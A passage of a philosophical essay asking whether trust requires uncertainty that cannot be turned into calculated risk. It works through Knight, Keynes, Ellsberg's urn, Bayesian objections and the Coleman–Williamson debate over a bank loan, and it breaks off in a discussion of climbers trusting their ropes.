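# Whether Trust Requires Uncertainty That Cannot Be Converted into Calculated Risk

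## Risk, uncertainty and the claim about trust

People rely on each other, and on tools and institutions, without being sure that they will get what they need, and much of this reliance is called trust. A patient takes the tablets a doctor prescribes, and a parent leaves a child with a neighbour for the afternoon. Every account of trust ties it to reliance with something at stake, but accounts disagree about the role of probability. Some theorists treat trust as a judgement of probability, so that the parent trusts the neighbour if she thinks the neighbour is likely enough to look after the child. Others hold that acting on known odds is a bet, and that a person trusts only when the chance of being let down cannot be converted into a calculated risk. This condition on trust is the uncertainty requirement. It bears on many kinds of dependence, including dependence on machine learning systems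 whose failures are hard to predict.

Whether trust requires uncertainty of this kind depends a good deal on what it means to say that a chance cannot be calculated. The literature on that question begins with two books published in 1921.

### Knight and Keynes

The American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. If every entrepreneur could foresee the future, competition would push the price of labour and materials up to the price of the finished goods, leaving no profit. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, pointed out that the same happens when entrepreneurs cannot foresee single events but know how probable each one is. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but he knows that a nearly constant share of them will, so he counts breakage among his costs, like wages, and passes it on to the customer. The owner of a single building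 cannot average out the chance of fire, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings can. A probability that somebody can measure therefore becomes a fixed cost and cannot be the source of profit.

Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. With a perfect die, a person can calculate that a six has one chance in six without throwing it. With fires, an insurer cannot calculate the probability from principles and has to count past cases, sorted into classes as alike as possible. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no set of similar decisions to count. He does some calculations and forms an opinion, and he probably also has an opinion about how reliable it is. Knight called this third kind of probability an estimate. He used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot.

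Knight qualified his distinction between risk and uncertainty in two ways that matter for trust. First, he thought counted cases and estimates differ only in degree, because nothing is absolutely unique. Someone could look up what share of factory extensions had succeeded, although he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the answer. Second, he held that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. In his description, the person expresses her confidence as so many successes in so many trials and feels about it as she would about any other odds. This makes it harder to base a theory of trust on his distinction, since many acts of trust look like single cases to the people who perform them. But he added that an intelligent person hardly ever treats a case as wholly isolated, except perhaps when her whole fortune or her life is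 at stake.

Another passage in Knight is hard to reconcile with the claim that trust requires uncertainty. He argued that an employer who cannot group similar business decisions can still group one man's past decisions and so judge how far to rely on him. Knight called this a probability judgement, though he conceded that it is mostly intuition. His account of how people are assessed is therefore closer to the theorists who treat trust as a judgement of probability than to those who rely most on his distinction between risk and uncertainty.

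John Maynard Keynes reached a similar conclusion through logic. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he defined a probability as the degree of belief that a body of evidence makes rational, and he denied that this degree always has a number. If a walker sees a high barometer and black clouds, the evidence conflicts, and Keynes thought there might be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not, less likely than not, or equally likely. This claim is stronger than the one about the factory, because the manufacturer only lacks enough similar cases to count, while the walker may be unable even to rank the two possibilities. Keynes's best-known examples, from a 1937 article, are the prospect of a European war and the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability about such things.

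### Ellsberg's urn

Forty years later the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg turned the distinction into a choice between bets. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion unknown to the player. She chooses a bet, draws one ball, and wins $100 or nothing, depending on the bet and the ball's colour.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
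|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose red over black when offered the top two bets, and black or yellow over red or yellow when offered the bottom two. Each choice seems sensible on its own, but no set of probabilities is consistent with both.

If the player attaches probabilities p(R), p(B) and p(Y) to red, black and yellow, then preferring red to black means that p(R) > p(B), because she wants the $100. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that p(B) + p(Y) > p(R) + p(Y). Subtracting p(Y) from both sides gives p(B) > p(R), which contradicts her first choice. Her feelings about money cannot explain the contradiction, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that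 an observer cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately.

The player seems to be after something other than a high probability. A bet on red wins with a chance of exactly one third, and a bet on black or yellow with a chance of exactly two thirds. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Ellsberg's name for this condition was ambiguity: the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities are not. He also gave a rule that reproduces the usual choices. The player scores each bet by mixing her best guess at the chance of winning with the worst chance the urn allows, and she gives the best guess a weight ρ between 0 and 1 according to her confidence in it:

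score = ρ × (best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (worst case)

If her best guess is 30 black and 30 yellow, red scores 1/3 and black scores ρ/3. Black or yellow scores 2/3, and red or yellow scores 1/3 + ρ/3. With ρ at one quarter, for instance, the scores are 1/3 against 1/12 in the first choice and 2/3 against 5/12 in the second. Whenever ρ is below 1, she prefers red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, so her choices follow a consistent rule even though no assignment of probabilities to the colours would produce them.

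Ellsberg's original evidence was informal. He put the bets to economists and statisticians, mostly at seminars where he presented the paper, and gave them time to reconsider. He cared more about whether thoughtful people would stand by the usual choices than about how many people made them. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu did not make those choices. Others did and had no regrets. Leonard Savage, whose theory the choices violate, was among those who made them. Laboratory studies from the mid-1960s on found the pattern often enough to make it a standard result, though a minority of participants prefer the ambiguous bets. Attitudes to ambiguity about other people's conduct need to be measured separately.

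### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians understand probability as a person's degree of belief, which she revises as evidence comes in. To them, talk of missing probabilities looks like a mistake. In *Truth and Probability*, an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, the English philosopher Frank Ramsey examined Keynes's views and then proposed that the bets people would accept reveal their degrees of belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same idea.

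Suppose a woman has lent her ladder to a neighbour who promised to return it by Sunday. She is asked to price a ticket that pays $100 if the ladder comes back on time, choosing a price at which she would as soon buy the ticket as sell it. She names $80, so her degree of belief is 0.8. She is then asked to price a ticket that pays $100 if the ladder does not come back on time. If she names $30, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $110, and since exactly one of them will pay, she is certain to lose $10. If she names $10, the bookmaker can buy both from her for $90 and collect $100, and again she is certain to lose $10. Only a price of $20 protects her. With more events and more tickets, the same reasoning yields the ordinary rules of probability, and it requires no data on how often borrowed ladders are returned.

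Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from a person's preferences among courses of action rather than from prices, and sets out seven postulates that those preferences should satisfy. One requires a complete and consistent ranking. Another, the core of what Savage called the sure-thing principle, is that a person should ignore any event in which her two options have the same result. He proved that someone who obeys all seven postulates acts as though she had attached a single probability to every event and then maximised expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The table above shows where the usual player goes wrong by this standard. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the yellow column should not affect either choice, and anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer red or yellow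 to black or yellow.

If this is right, the woman with the ladder has a probability for her neighbour's good faith even if she has never thought of it as one, and a few questions will reveal it. The same is true of anyone with coherent preferences about anyone else. On this view, trust does not require the absence of a probability, because otherwise nobody with coherent preferences would ever trust, which is absurd. Bayesians can add that the line between risk and uncertainty was never sharp. Even a casino cannot rule out a warped wheel or a crooked croupier, and its probabilities differ from the woman's 0.8 only in being better founded.

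Howard Raiffa, replying in the same issue of the journal, tried to show that players who make the usual choices and stand by them contradict themselves. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet is in force. Under plan A, heads gives the bet on red and tails gives the bet on black or yellow. Under plan B, heads gives the bet on black and tails gives the bet on red or yellow. The usual player prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands, so she ought to prefer plan A. Yet both plans win with a chance of exactly one half, whatever ball is drawn, so she has no reason to prefer either. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem. This seems fair, though Raiffa's argument does show that the usual preferences have a drawback, since a player with a coin can protect herself against the unknown mixture. She still doesn't learn how many of the balls are black.

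### Numbers that rest on no evidence

Defenders of incalculable uncertainty rest their case on this gap between having a number to act on and having evidence for it. A Bayesian who knows nothing about the mixture of black and yellow balls will probably put black at one third, by symmetry with yellow. She will also put red at one third, but the evidence behind the two figures is very different, and this affects how they respond to new evidence. If she starts by treating every number of black balls from 0 to 60 as equally likely, then draws a black ball and puts it back, her probability for black on the next draw rises from 33% to about 45%, while her probability for red does not change.

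A Bayesian will object that her own theory produced the 45%, so it does account for the difference. She is right, so the distinction between risk and uncertainty reappears within the theory as a difference in how far a little evidence would move a probability. Knight had already considered a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls. If the man must bet, he has to act as though the chances were even, but Knight still distinguished this from the knowledge of someone who has counted the balls.

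The Bayesian objection therefore defeats the uncertainty requirement only if "no probability" means no number that a person could bet by, since such a number can always be found. It does not defeat the requirement if a probability counts as available only when the evidence fixes it. This evidential reading is the one worth testing, but it faces Knight's problem of degree. Evidence can fix a probability precisely, roughly or hardly at all, and the requirement's defenders need to explain how imprecise the probability must be for trust.

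Savage also limited his own theory to what he called small worlds, decisions whose possible states, options and consequences a person can list in full. He thought nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess by surveying every possibility in advance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report that he called it "ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds. They use "large world" for situations in which states and consequences are neither known nor knowable. The urn is a small world, and anyone could discover its missing proportion by tipping out the balls and counting them.

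In a 2025 book review for Project Syndicate, Janeway gives the example of a young analyst at a French bank in 1913 who has to forecast the price of Russian bonds over five years. He has decades of prices, covering a lost war and an uprising, but by 1918 the bonds are worthless. The event that mattered had no counterpart in the record from which he would have drawn his probabilities. A determined Bayesian would advise him to add "something else" to his forecast and give it a probability, say 5%. But expected utility also needs a value for each outcome, and it is hard to value an outcome that one cannot describe. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, whose book is among those reviewed, rejects the radical uncertainty of Knight and Keynes, but the review quotes him conceding that "sometimes we cannot conceptualize all the possibilities".

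Writers in this area use "uncertainty" for different things. Benk and Sokol reserve it for large worlds and call the urn's condition ambiguity, while the economist Richard Zeckhauser calls the urn's condition uncertainty and that of large worlds ignorance. "Incalculable uncertainty", or Knightian uncertainty, covers both conditions, whether the evidence fixes no single probability or does not even show which outcomes are possible.

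### Reliance, trust and a bet on black

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will perform as needed. People rely on floorboards, timetables and strangers' driving. Trust involves reliance and, on most accounts, something more, such as a belief about the other party's motives or a readiness to feel betrayed. The difference is clearest after a failure. A commuter is annoyed when his train breaks down, but he may feel entitled to an apology if a friend forgets to give him a promised lift.

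Researchers do not always separate trust from reliance in practice. Benk and Sokol observe that studies of AI-assisted decisions treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as distinct ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the system's predictions. Such a count is evidence that users relied on the system, but not necessarily that they trusted it.

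Relying on something without knowing the odds is not enough for trust, even when the person relying on it has a real stake in the outcome. Suppose a player bets on drawing a black ball from the urn and, before the draw, orders a $100 coat that she can pay for only out of her winnings. She is relying on a black ball, she stands to lose if she does not get one, and no evidence fixes her chance of getting it. It would still be odd to say that she trusts the urn. If the ball is yellow, she has been rash or unlucky, and she has nobody to reproach. The example does not refute the claim that trust requires incalculable uncertainty, because that claim does not say such uncertainty is sufficient.

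She may well trust the person who filled the urn. But then she trusts him just as much when she bets on red, with a one-in-three chance of winning, since she has only his word that the urn contains 30 red balls. The review in Project Syndicate also discusses the 2002 lectures of the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that trust is not intrinsic to systems and that the people who work in them have to earn it. The urn example is consistent with her view, and it also shows that a calculated risk can depend on trust in whoever supplied the figures.

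### Three versions of the requirement

The claim that "the chance of being let down cannot be converted into risk" leaves open who cannot convert it. It has at least three readings, which are easy to confuse.

| Version | A person trusts only if | A case of trust that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | nobody could obtain a probability of her being let down | Somebody, perhaps an insurer, has good failure statistics |
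| Ignorance | she herself has no such probability | She knows the figure |
| Uncalculated reliance | she does not consult one | She looks at the figure and decides by it |

The impossibility version is the most demanding of the three, as long as "probability" means the same thing in each. If nobody can get a figure, the person who trusts has none and cannot consult one. Someone who plainly trusts while deciding by the odds would therefore be a counterexample to all three versions. Someone who plainly trusts without having the statistics, when some distant office does have them, is a counterexample only to the impossibility version.

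Failure records and test results can refute the impossibility version more easily than they can confirm it, because a figure that nobody has today may exist next year. The version also implies, strangely, that if a statistician published how often neighbours return ladders, the woman with the ladder would have to stop trusting her neighbour that day, even if she never read the figure and neither of them had changed.

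Testing the ignorance version of the claim requires evidence about what the truster knows. An experimenter can ask her directly, or infer a probability from the bets she accepts. According to the Bayesian argument, bets will yield a probability from anyone with coherent preferences, even someone with no evidence, so a researcher who uses them also has to find out what evidence, if any, the probability is based on.

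The uncalculated reliance version is about how a person reaches her decision, and neither failure records nor her stock of knowledge can settle that. Useful evidence would show whether she looks up the odds when she can easily do so, and whether her decision changes when the odds do. Her choices alone are poor evidence because, by Savage's theorem, a consistent chooser acts as though she had calculated. The same choices could therefore come from someone who worked out the odds or from someone who never considered them.

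Each of these tests also needs a case that both sides accept as trust. But when a person knows the odds and goes ahead, a defender of the requirement can reply that she was only betting. If that reply is always available, no case could count against the requirement, and it becomes a stipulation about how to use the word "trust". A fair test has to identify trust by a sign that doesn't involve probability. The most promising sign is the one that distinguished the friend from the train, which is whether the person would feel wronged or merely unlucky if let down.

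## A bank loan agreed in minutes, and whether a calculated bet is trust

A Norwegian shipowner once telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, because he needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. The manager of the bank's Norwegian department agreed to lend him the money without a signed contract or any other paperwork. The American sociologist James Coleman took the story from Joseph Wechsberg's *The Merchant Bankers* (1966) and retold it in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) as a clear case of trust. Coleman wrote that the bank had only the shipowner's intention to repay and the manager's belief that the shipowner was honest and could afford to repay.

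Coleman then explained the loan as a bet that a rational lender would take. If he was right on both points, a person can trust and calculate in a single act, which casts serious doubt on the uncertainty requirement.

### Coleman's rule

Let p be the chance that the shipowner repays, G the bank's gain if he does, and L its loss if he does not. The bank's expected result is pG − (1 − p)L, and a rational lender goes ahead if this is above zero. That means pG must exceed (1 − p)L, and dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's rule:

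p / (1 − p) > L / G

The left side is the odds of repayment, and the right side is the possible loss divided by the possible gain. With a loss of £200,000 and an assumed gain of £10,000, L/G is 20, so p has to be above 20/21, or about 95.2%. A banker who thought repayment very likely, with a 94% chance, should still refuse the loan. The threshold falls if the loan brings in later business or the bank can recover some of its money.

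| Terms of the loan | Loss | Gain | Lend if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan alone | £200,000 | £10,000 | 95.2% |
| Repayment also leads to business worth £40,000 | £200,000 | £50,000 | 80.0% |
| The bank could recover half the money by seizing the ship | £100,000 | £10,000 | 90.9% |
| Both the later business and the claim on the ship | £100,000 | £50,000 | 66.7% |

The rule explains well why trust is harder to justify when more is at stake. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, count this as a strength of the betting view. Their example is the organiser of a protest group under a repressive government. She may go to prison if a new recruit informs on her, so she has to be surer of him than she would if she had less to lose.

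To apply Coleman's rule, the lender only has to know on which side of the threshold the probability lies, although Coleman described the rule as maximising utility "under risk", which suggests that the lender knows the probability itself. If what the banker knows about the shipowner fits any figure from 97% to 99.5%, he should make the loan even on the least favourable terms in the table. If the range is 90% to 99%, the rule doesn't settle the decision on those terms, but he should still lend on the most favourable ones. Ellsberg's formula, which mixes a best guess with the worst case, can settle the doubtful decision. With a best guess of 98% and a worst case of 90%, the result passes the 95.2% threshold only if the banker gives his best guess a weight of about two thirds or more. A person can therefore calculate a bet under ambiguity, so calling the loan a bet doesn't settle whether the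 banker faced calculable risk.

### Trust as a belief about the borrower

Coleman treats trust as the act of placing the bet. In *Can We Trust Trust?* (1988), the Italian sociologist Diego Gambetta instead defined it as the belief behind the bet, a particular level of the subjective probability that someone will perform a certain action. He thought people call someone trustworthy when they find this probability high enough to consider cooperating with that person. On this definition, the manager trusts the shipowner before deciding whether to lend, and could still trust him while refusing the loan because the bank was short of cash.

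Gambetta also called ignorance or uncertainty about other people's behaviour central to trust. He meant that nobody knows another person completely, which applies equally to a lender with excellent repayment records and a lender with none. Both lenders can trust under his definition, because a subjective probability can rest on records or on a hunch. Neither his definition nor Coleman's rule supports any of the three versions of the uncertainty requirement.

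Both accounts count some cases as trust that few people would. By Coleman's rule, a man who can lend £1,000 and stands to gain £15,000 should do so if the chance of repayment is above 6.25%. If he puts the chance at 10% and lends, he is placing trust, in Coleman's sense, in someone he thinks is 90% likely to cheat him. Gambetta's definition has a similar problem, since what counts as "high enough" depends on the possible gain. It also ignores where the probability comes from. A banker may be 99% sure of repayment because a court would otherwise sell the borrower's house, in which case his confidence is in the court.

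The American political scientist Russell Hardin added a condition about motives. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he held that one person trusts another when she believes that he has reasons of his own to take her interests into account, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. Hardin called this encapsulated interest and held that it takes more than interests that happen to coincide. A shipowner who will need the same London banker again next year has a reason to look after the banker's money. If the banker lends believing this, he trusts the shipowner.

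Hardin, like Gambetta, thought trust is a belief that comes in degrees and responds to evidence. In his view, people's estimate of the risk already expresses how far they trust, so they don't make a separate decision to trust. If a banker studied a shipowner's record and became surer that the shipowner valued their relationship, Hardin would say the banker had come to trust him more. So Hardin too rejects every version of the uncertainty requirement, though he agrees with its defenders that trust involves more than favourable odds.

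### Williamson's objection

The economist Oliver Williamson agreed with Coleman that the loan was a calculated bet but denied that it was trust. Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, defined calculation by four conditions. The parties know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take whatever precautions are worth the cost, go ahead only if they expect a net gain, and, if several partners are available, choose the one from whom they expect the largest gain.

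Williamson thought that the Hambros loan fitted this pattern, because no other bank knew the shipowner as well or had such good prospects of doing business with him later. In Coleman's rule, the manager's knowledge bears on p and the later business raises G. If these considerations explain the loan, adding that the manager trusted the shipowner either repeats them or suggests a further motive that played no part. Williamson concluded that talk of trust in commerce with cost-effective safeguards is "redundant at best and can be misleading".

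*How much Trust can Economists Cope with?* (Heim, 2013), a master's thesis on the article, illustrates the point with a craftsman who depends on a subcontractor for parts. The craftsman makes the subcontractor liable for delays, asks for warranties and offers the prospect of a long contract if the parts are good. Once these arrangements are in place, calling the relationship "trust" explains little more. Williamson also worried that if social scientists describe calculated transactions in warm terms like "trust", innocent people will take them literally, fail to protect themselves and lose out to the cynical.

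His claim that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms" is stronger and needs a separate argument. In his view, someone who trusts another person does not monitor them, interprets disappointments charitably, and treats the relationship as all or nothing. A calculating person monitors whenever it is worthwhile, gives little weight to a partner's excuses, and leaves when a better offer arrives. No one can do both, so if commerce is calculating throughout, it has no room for trust. He allowed for real trust only among family, friends and lovers, and even there he called it only "nearly" non-calculative.

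Later writers have sometimes misclassified Williamson. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, list him with Coleman and Hardin among those who define trust as choosing the risky option. Of the three, only Coleman belongs on that list. Williamson quoted such definitions to argue that nobody should use the word "trust" for what they describe, and Hardin defines trust as a belief, which a person can hold without choosing anything.

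Of the three versions of the uncertainty requirement, Williamson's account supports uncalculated reliance. It does not depend on whether statistics exist or whether the person trusting knows them. Williamson could say that a woman trusts her husband even if she has read that a large share of marriages end in divorce, provided that she does not let that figure guide how she conducts her marriage.

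Williamson's treatment of the loan is less secure than his account of marriage. He required the parties to know the probabilities, but as Cohen (2014) points out in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, he never worked out the bank's expected return. He assumed that calculation explains what business people do, then found an example that could plausibly be explained that way. The French sociologist Lucien Karpik objects that Williamson confuses calculation with judgement. The manager presumably had formed a view of the shipowner over years of dealing with Norwegian shipping. That view is more like the opinion of Knight's manufacturer about enlarging his factory than an insurer's count of fires. Karpik defends the use of "trust" in markets on these grounds, which puts him nearest to uncalculated reliance, if judging a person is not a way of calculating.

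### The view from outside

In *On the Uses of "Trust"*, the legal scholar Richard Craswell (1993) attacked the exemption for family and friends. He granted that people in close relationships may believe they are not calculating, and that perhaps they ought not to see themselves as calculators. But if they always do what a calculating person would do, he argued, calculation is the simpler explanation, and an analyst can disregard their thoughts and model a husband and wife as if they had calculated every move.

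The word "always" matters a good deal. Suppose a wife whose husband has come home late three nights running could telephone his office for free but does not. An analyst can make the calculating model fit by adding a cost, such as the harm to the marriage if her husband found out that she had checked. But if the analyst may add any cost after seeing what she did, the model will fit every marriage and predict nothing. He has to say beforehand what would make her call. Even a model that passed this test would describe only what she does, while the uncalculated reliance version concerns how she comes to do it. Craswell supports no version of the requirement, but he does not refute that version.

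Craswell leaves Williamson with an awkward choice. If it is enough that the Hambros manager acted as a calculating lender would, the same standard makes trust redundant in marriages too. If what people are thinking matters in marriage, it also matters at the bank, and somebody would have to find out what the manager was thinking. Williamson (1993) replied in the same issue with *Calculated Trust, a Reply to Craswell's Comment on Williamson*, a title very close to the phrase he had called a contradiction in terms.

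Williamson had already conceded part of Craswell's case in the original article. According to Heim, Williamson thought that spouses and friends should keep calculation out of their relationships because the relationships work better without it. That is itself a calculated reason, and Williamson wrote that "calculativeness is thus pervasive". Heim argues that Williamson must accept either that calculation is everywhere and there is no non-calculative trust, or that such trust exists and calculation has limits.

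Craswell's position also has an internal tension. Like Williamson, he worried that people who calculate all day at work might lose the ability to stop at home, even when they wanted to for the sake of a loving relationship. If this habit of mind can damage a marriage, an analyst predicting how the marriage will go needs to take it into account.

### Known odds and full protection

In 2014 the *Journal of Trust Research* devoted a special issue to the dispute. Guido Möllering, who introduced it, analysed 432 articles that had cited Williamson's article and concluded that the debate was partly about the experience of Knightian uncertainty. The word "experience" implies that this uncertainty is a matter of the trusting person's position, so his view is closest to the ignorance version, though he names it as an issue for research and not as a condition of trust.

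James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, gives uncertainty the largest role of anyone in the debate. He calls the person who depends on another the principal, and the person depended on the agent. He takes Williamson to hold that a principal relies on an agent only when safeguards give the agent an incentive to behave well. A principal with such safeguards is not vulnerable and cannot be betrayed, so Williamson denies that this is trust. James replies that the argument works only under risk. Under uncertainty, it is hard to identify and set up safeguards that fully secure the agent's good conduct. However carefully the principal calculates, she must still rely partly on the agent's moral character, so the agent can betray her.

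Work on the limits of human reasoning supports this. *Trust under bounded rationality* credits Rosanas (2016) with showing that if people had unlimited powers of reasoning, Williamson would be right and trust would be another name for risk. The paper also describes what James had earlier called the trust paradox. If someone changes the rewards so that both parties have an incentive to do what is best for both, they no longer need to trust each other.

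James is persuasive about what uncertainty does to safeguards, but less so if he means that betrayal requires uncertainty. If good records show a 98% chance of repayment, and the gain and loss are as before, the expected gain is 0.98 × £10,000 − 0.02 × £200,000, or £5,800, so the bank should lend. An insurer offers to cover the loss for £12,000, which is more than the bank would make on the loan, so the manager sensibly lends without cover. If the shipowner then keeps the money, the bank is £200,000 poorer, and the manager has the same complaint against him as if he had never seen a figure, because knowing the odds did not protect the bank.

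| | Evidence fixes the odds | No evidence fixes the odds |
|---|---|---|
| **No cover for the loss** | The lender knows that 2 in 100 such borrowers default, and he may meet one of them | The lender has never dealt with a borrower like this one, and he may lose everything |
| **Full cover for the loss** | An insurer with good records pays if the borrower defaults | A government has guaranteed the loan, whatever the borrower does |

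The lender is exposed to the borrower's dishonesty throughout the top row and protected from it throughout the bottom row. When protected, he may have to trust the insurer or the government instead, just as the player in Ellsberg's game has to trust whoever filled the urn.

James could answer that uncertainty and vulnerability are connected even if they are separate. When the odds are known, someone can usually sell insurance, but nobody can write a contract for events that nobody has thought of. This plausibly explains why gaps in protection are so common. Uncertainty is then a reliable source of vulnerability, but not the only one, since the uninsured loan at 98% also leaves the lender vulnerable. James comes closest to the impossibility version because the uncertainty he has in mind belongs to the setting. He can still consistently let his principal calculate, because she can use rough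 estimates where the evidence fixes no probability.

Nickel and Vaesen similarly fail to distinguish knowledge from protection. They imagine hiring a company to dredge a harbour, a job that can expose living things to contaminants in the mud. The client could try to quantify the danger, or she could rely on the company to know the right methods and follow them. They hold that the more she investigates the company's history, monitors its work and insures against its failures, the less she needs to trust it. This is clearly true of insurance, which makes her less dependent on the company doing the job properly. Monitoring also makes her less dependent if she can step in when something goes wrong. But if she merely learns how many of the company's past jobs went badly, she is as exposed as before unless she acts on that knowledge.

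### Relying on a promise

Cohen argues for James's conclusion in a different way. He agrees with Williamson that "trust" is redundant if it means a calculated risk, and he thinks this rules out most definitions in management research. An influential one, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects him to do something important. In Cohen's view this is still an attitude to a risk. It would not help to say that the manager made the loan on a gut feeling. What he called trust would still be a bet on Coleman's definition, or an expectation on Gambetta's, even if his reasons for it were emotional.

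Cohen therefore separates what trust is from why someone trusts. He proposes that trusting a person to do something means relying on that person's commitment to do it. The commitment may be an explicit promise, as when a friend agrees to collect someone's children from school, or it may come with a role. A taxi driver who accepts a passenger undertakes to drive with due care, and a doctor undertakes not to let a drug maker's payments lead him to prescribe its drug.

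People can accept a commitment for thoroughly calculated reasons. In Cohen's main example, a firm relies on a supplier's undertaking to deliver by a certain date. The firm has studied the supplier's record and knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It has allowed extra time in case of delay, expects to profit, and has chosen the most profitable supplier available. All four of Williamson's conditions hold, yet the firm still trusts the supplier if it relies on the undertaking. If it went without a contract merely because the supplier would lose money by being late, it would be betting. The two transactions look alike from outside but differ in what the firm relies on.

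Williamson can also use this separation to escape the dilemma that Heim describes. Calculation can give a couple good practical reasons not to check up on each other, and they can then live together without checking or calculating.

Cohen accepts one of Williamson's three marks of genuine trust, that someone who trusts gives up monitoring, along with contracts and other means of compulsion, at least for the part of the deal in which she trusts. He doubts the other two, that trust is forgiving and that it is all or nothing. A mother may trust a neighbour to collect her sons but stop trusting the neighbour the first time she forgets, and a man may trust his brother with everything except the car. Cohen suggests that Williamson was describing marriage and friendship more than trust.

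Cohen anticipates the objection that the supplier's promise is irrelevant if profit alone would have justified the deal. He replies that a firm without a contract is exposed to changes in the market, and that it trusts if it is prepared to rely on the commitment should those changes come. This makes trust depend on a readiness that may never be seen. We could test for it by changing the loan story so that the shipowner says on the telephone that he expects to repay but promises nothing, and the manager still puts the chance of repayment at 98%. If the manager now refuses, he was relying on the promise in the original case, whereas if he still lends, he was betting. The estimate has to stay at 98% because a promise is also evidence, and a manager who refuses only because his estimate has dropped to 90% was using the promise as an input to Coleman's rule.

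Cohen's position counts against all three versions of the uncertainty requirement. A lender can have the repayment figures, look at them, base his decision on them and still trust the borrower, as long as he relies on the borrower's word. Cohen also doesn't need uncertainty to explain why betrayal is possible, since a person who breaks a commitment without excuse has done wrong, however accurately anyone predicted it. James traces betrayal to reliance on moral character, whereas for Cohen the particular promise is enough.

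### Trust before any calculation

All these accounts begin with someone deciding whether to rely on another person. The sociologist Morten Frederiksen questions that starting point. He draws on the Danish phenomenologist K. E. Løgstrup, who thought of trust as people's default attitude to one another, which falters only when something arouses suspicion. On this view, trust and calculation are both ways of dealing with people, and trust is not the result of a decision.

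On this view, the manager may not have weighed anything. He heard a familiar voice ask for a familiar kind of help, and he would have started to calculate only if something had seemed wrong, such as a request to send the money to an account he did not know. Like Williamson, Frederiksen holds that trust and calculation are different and supports the uncalculated reliance version. But he sees no reason to assign calculation to the market and trust to the home, since people can calculate about relatives and deal with business contacts out of habit.

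His argument makes it plausible that much trust begins without calculation, but it does not follow that trust ends when calculation begins. A manager who hears an odd request, checks the shipowner's record and is satisfied may go back to taking him at his word. Løgstrup might say that the manager stopped trusting the shipowner during the check and then started again, while Cohen might say that the manager trusted him throughout.

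### Dishonesty and bad luck

The previous test for trust was whether a person would feel wronged or merely unlucky if things went badly. Coleman's description of the loan allows for both, because the manager believed that the shipowner was both honest and able to pay. If each belief had a 99% chance of being true, and the two were independent, the chance of repayment would be about 98%. Roughly half the failures would come from honest men whose ships sank or whose trade collapsed, and the rest from men who could have paid but did not. A lender who knew these figures exactly would still have a grievance against the dishonest borrowers, and it would be odd to call him merely unlucky.

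This favours Cohen over Williamson, but a grievance alone does not prove that there was trust. The man who lends £1,000 at a one-in-ten chance of repayment is also wronged if the borrower cheats him, yet he hardly trusted the borrower, since he expected to be cheated and thought the possible return worth the risk. Unlike him, the lender with a 98% chance of repayment may be relying on the borrower's word.

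We can't tell from the story whether the Hambros manager had it. The lack of paperwork is weaker evidence than it looks, because English law generally enforces a spoken promise to repay a loan, and he may have been counting on the courts. Cohen recommends finding out whether business partners really give up contracts and monitoring, then interviewing them about their reasons, but nobody reports having interviewed the manager on these points. He also had no figures on how often Norwegian shipowners repay loans arranged by telephone, and the 98% that makes Cohen's case so strong is an assumption added to the story. His loan therefore cannot show whether trust is possible when the failure rate is known.

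## A climbing rope, and trust where failure rates are known

A climber relies on her rope to stop her if she falls, and she has good evidence that it will. Under the European standard, samples of a single rope must hold at least five successive drops of an 80-kilogram weight before the maker can sell that model. Ropes rarely break, and investigators trace most breaks to sharp rock or acid. Climbers have evidence of a kind the Hambros manager lacked, yet they still talk of trusting their ropes, and few people outside philosophy would find the word odd.

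In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen builds a theory of trust on cases like this one. If he is right, people can trust something whose failures are rare and well understood. That would refute the impossibility version of the uncertainty requirement, under which a person trusts only if nobody could obtain the odds. It would also cast doubt on the ignorance version, since climbers usually know how safe their ropes are.

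### Relying without questioning

Nguyen compares a novice with an experienced climber. The novice has read that modern ropes do not break in normal use, and she has chosen a careful belayer, the partner who holds the other end. She still starts to worry halfway up the wall. She is relying on the rope to keep her alive, but in Nguyen's view she does not yet trust it. The experienced climber gives the rope no thought and concentrates on the climb. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has novices jump off just above their last anchor until they are bored, then climb a little higher and do it again. They already had good reason to think the rope would hold when they first jumped, and the practice gets them to stop asking whether it will.

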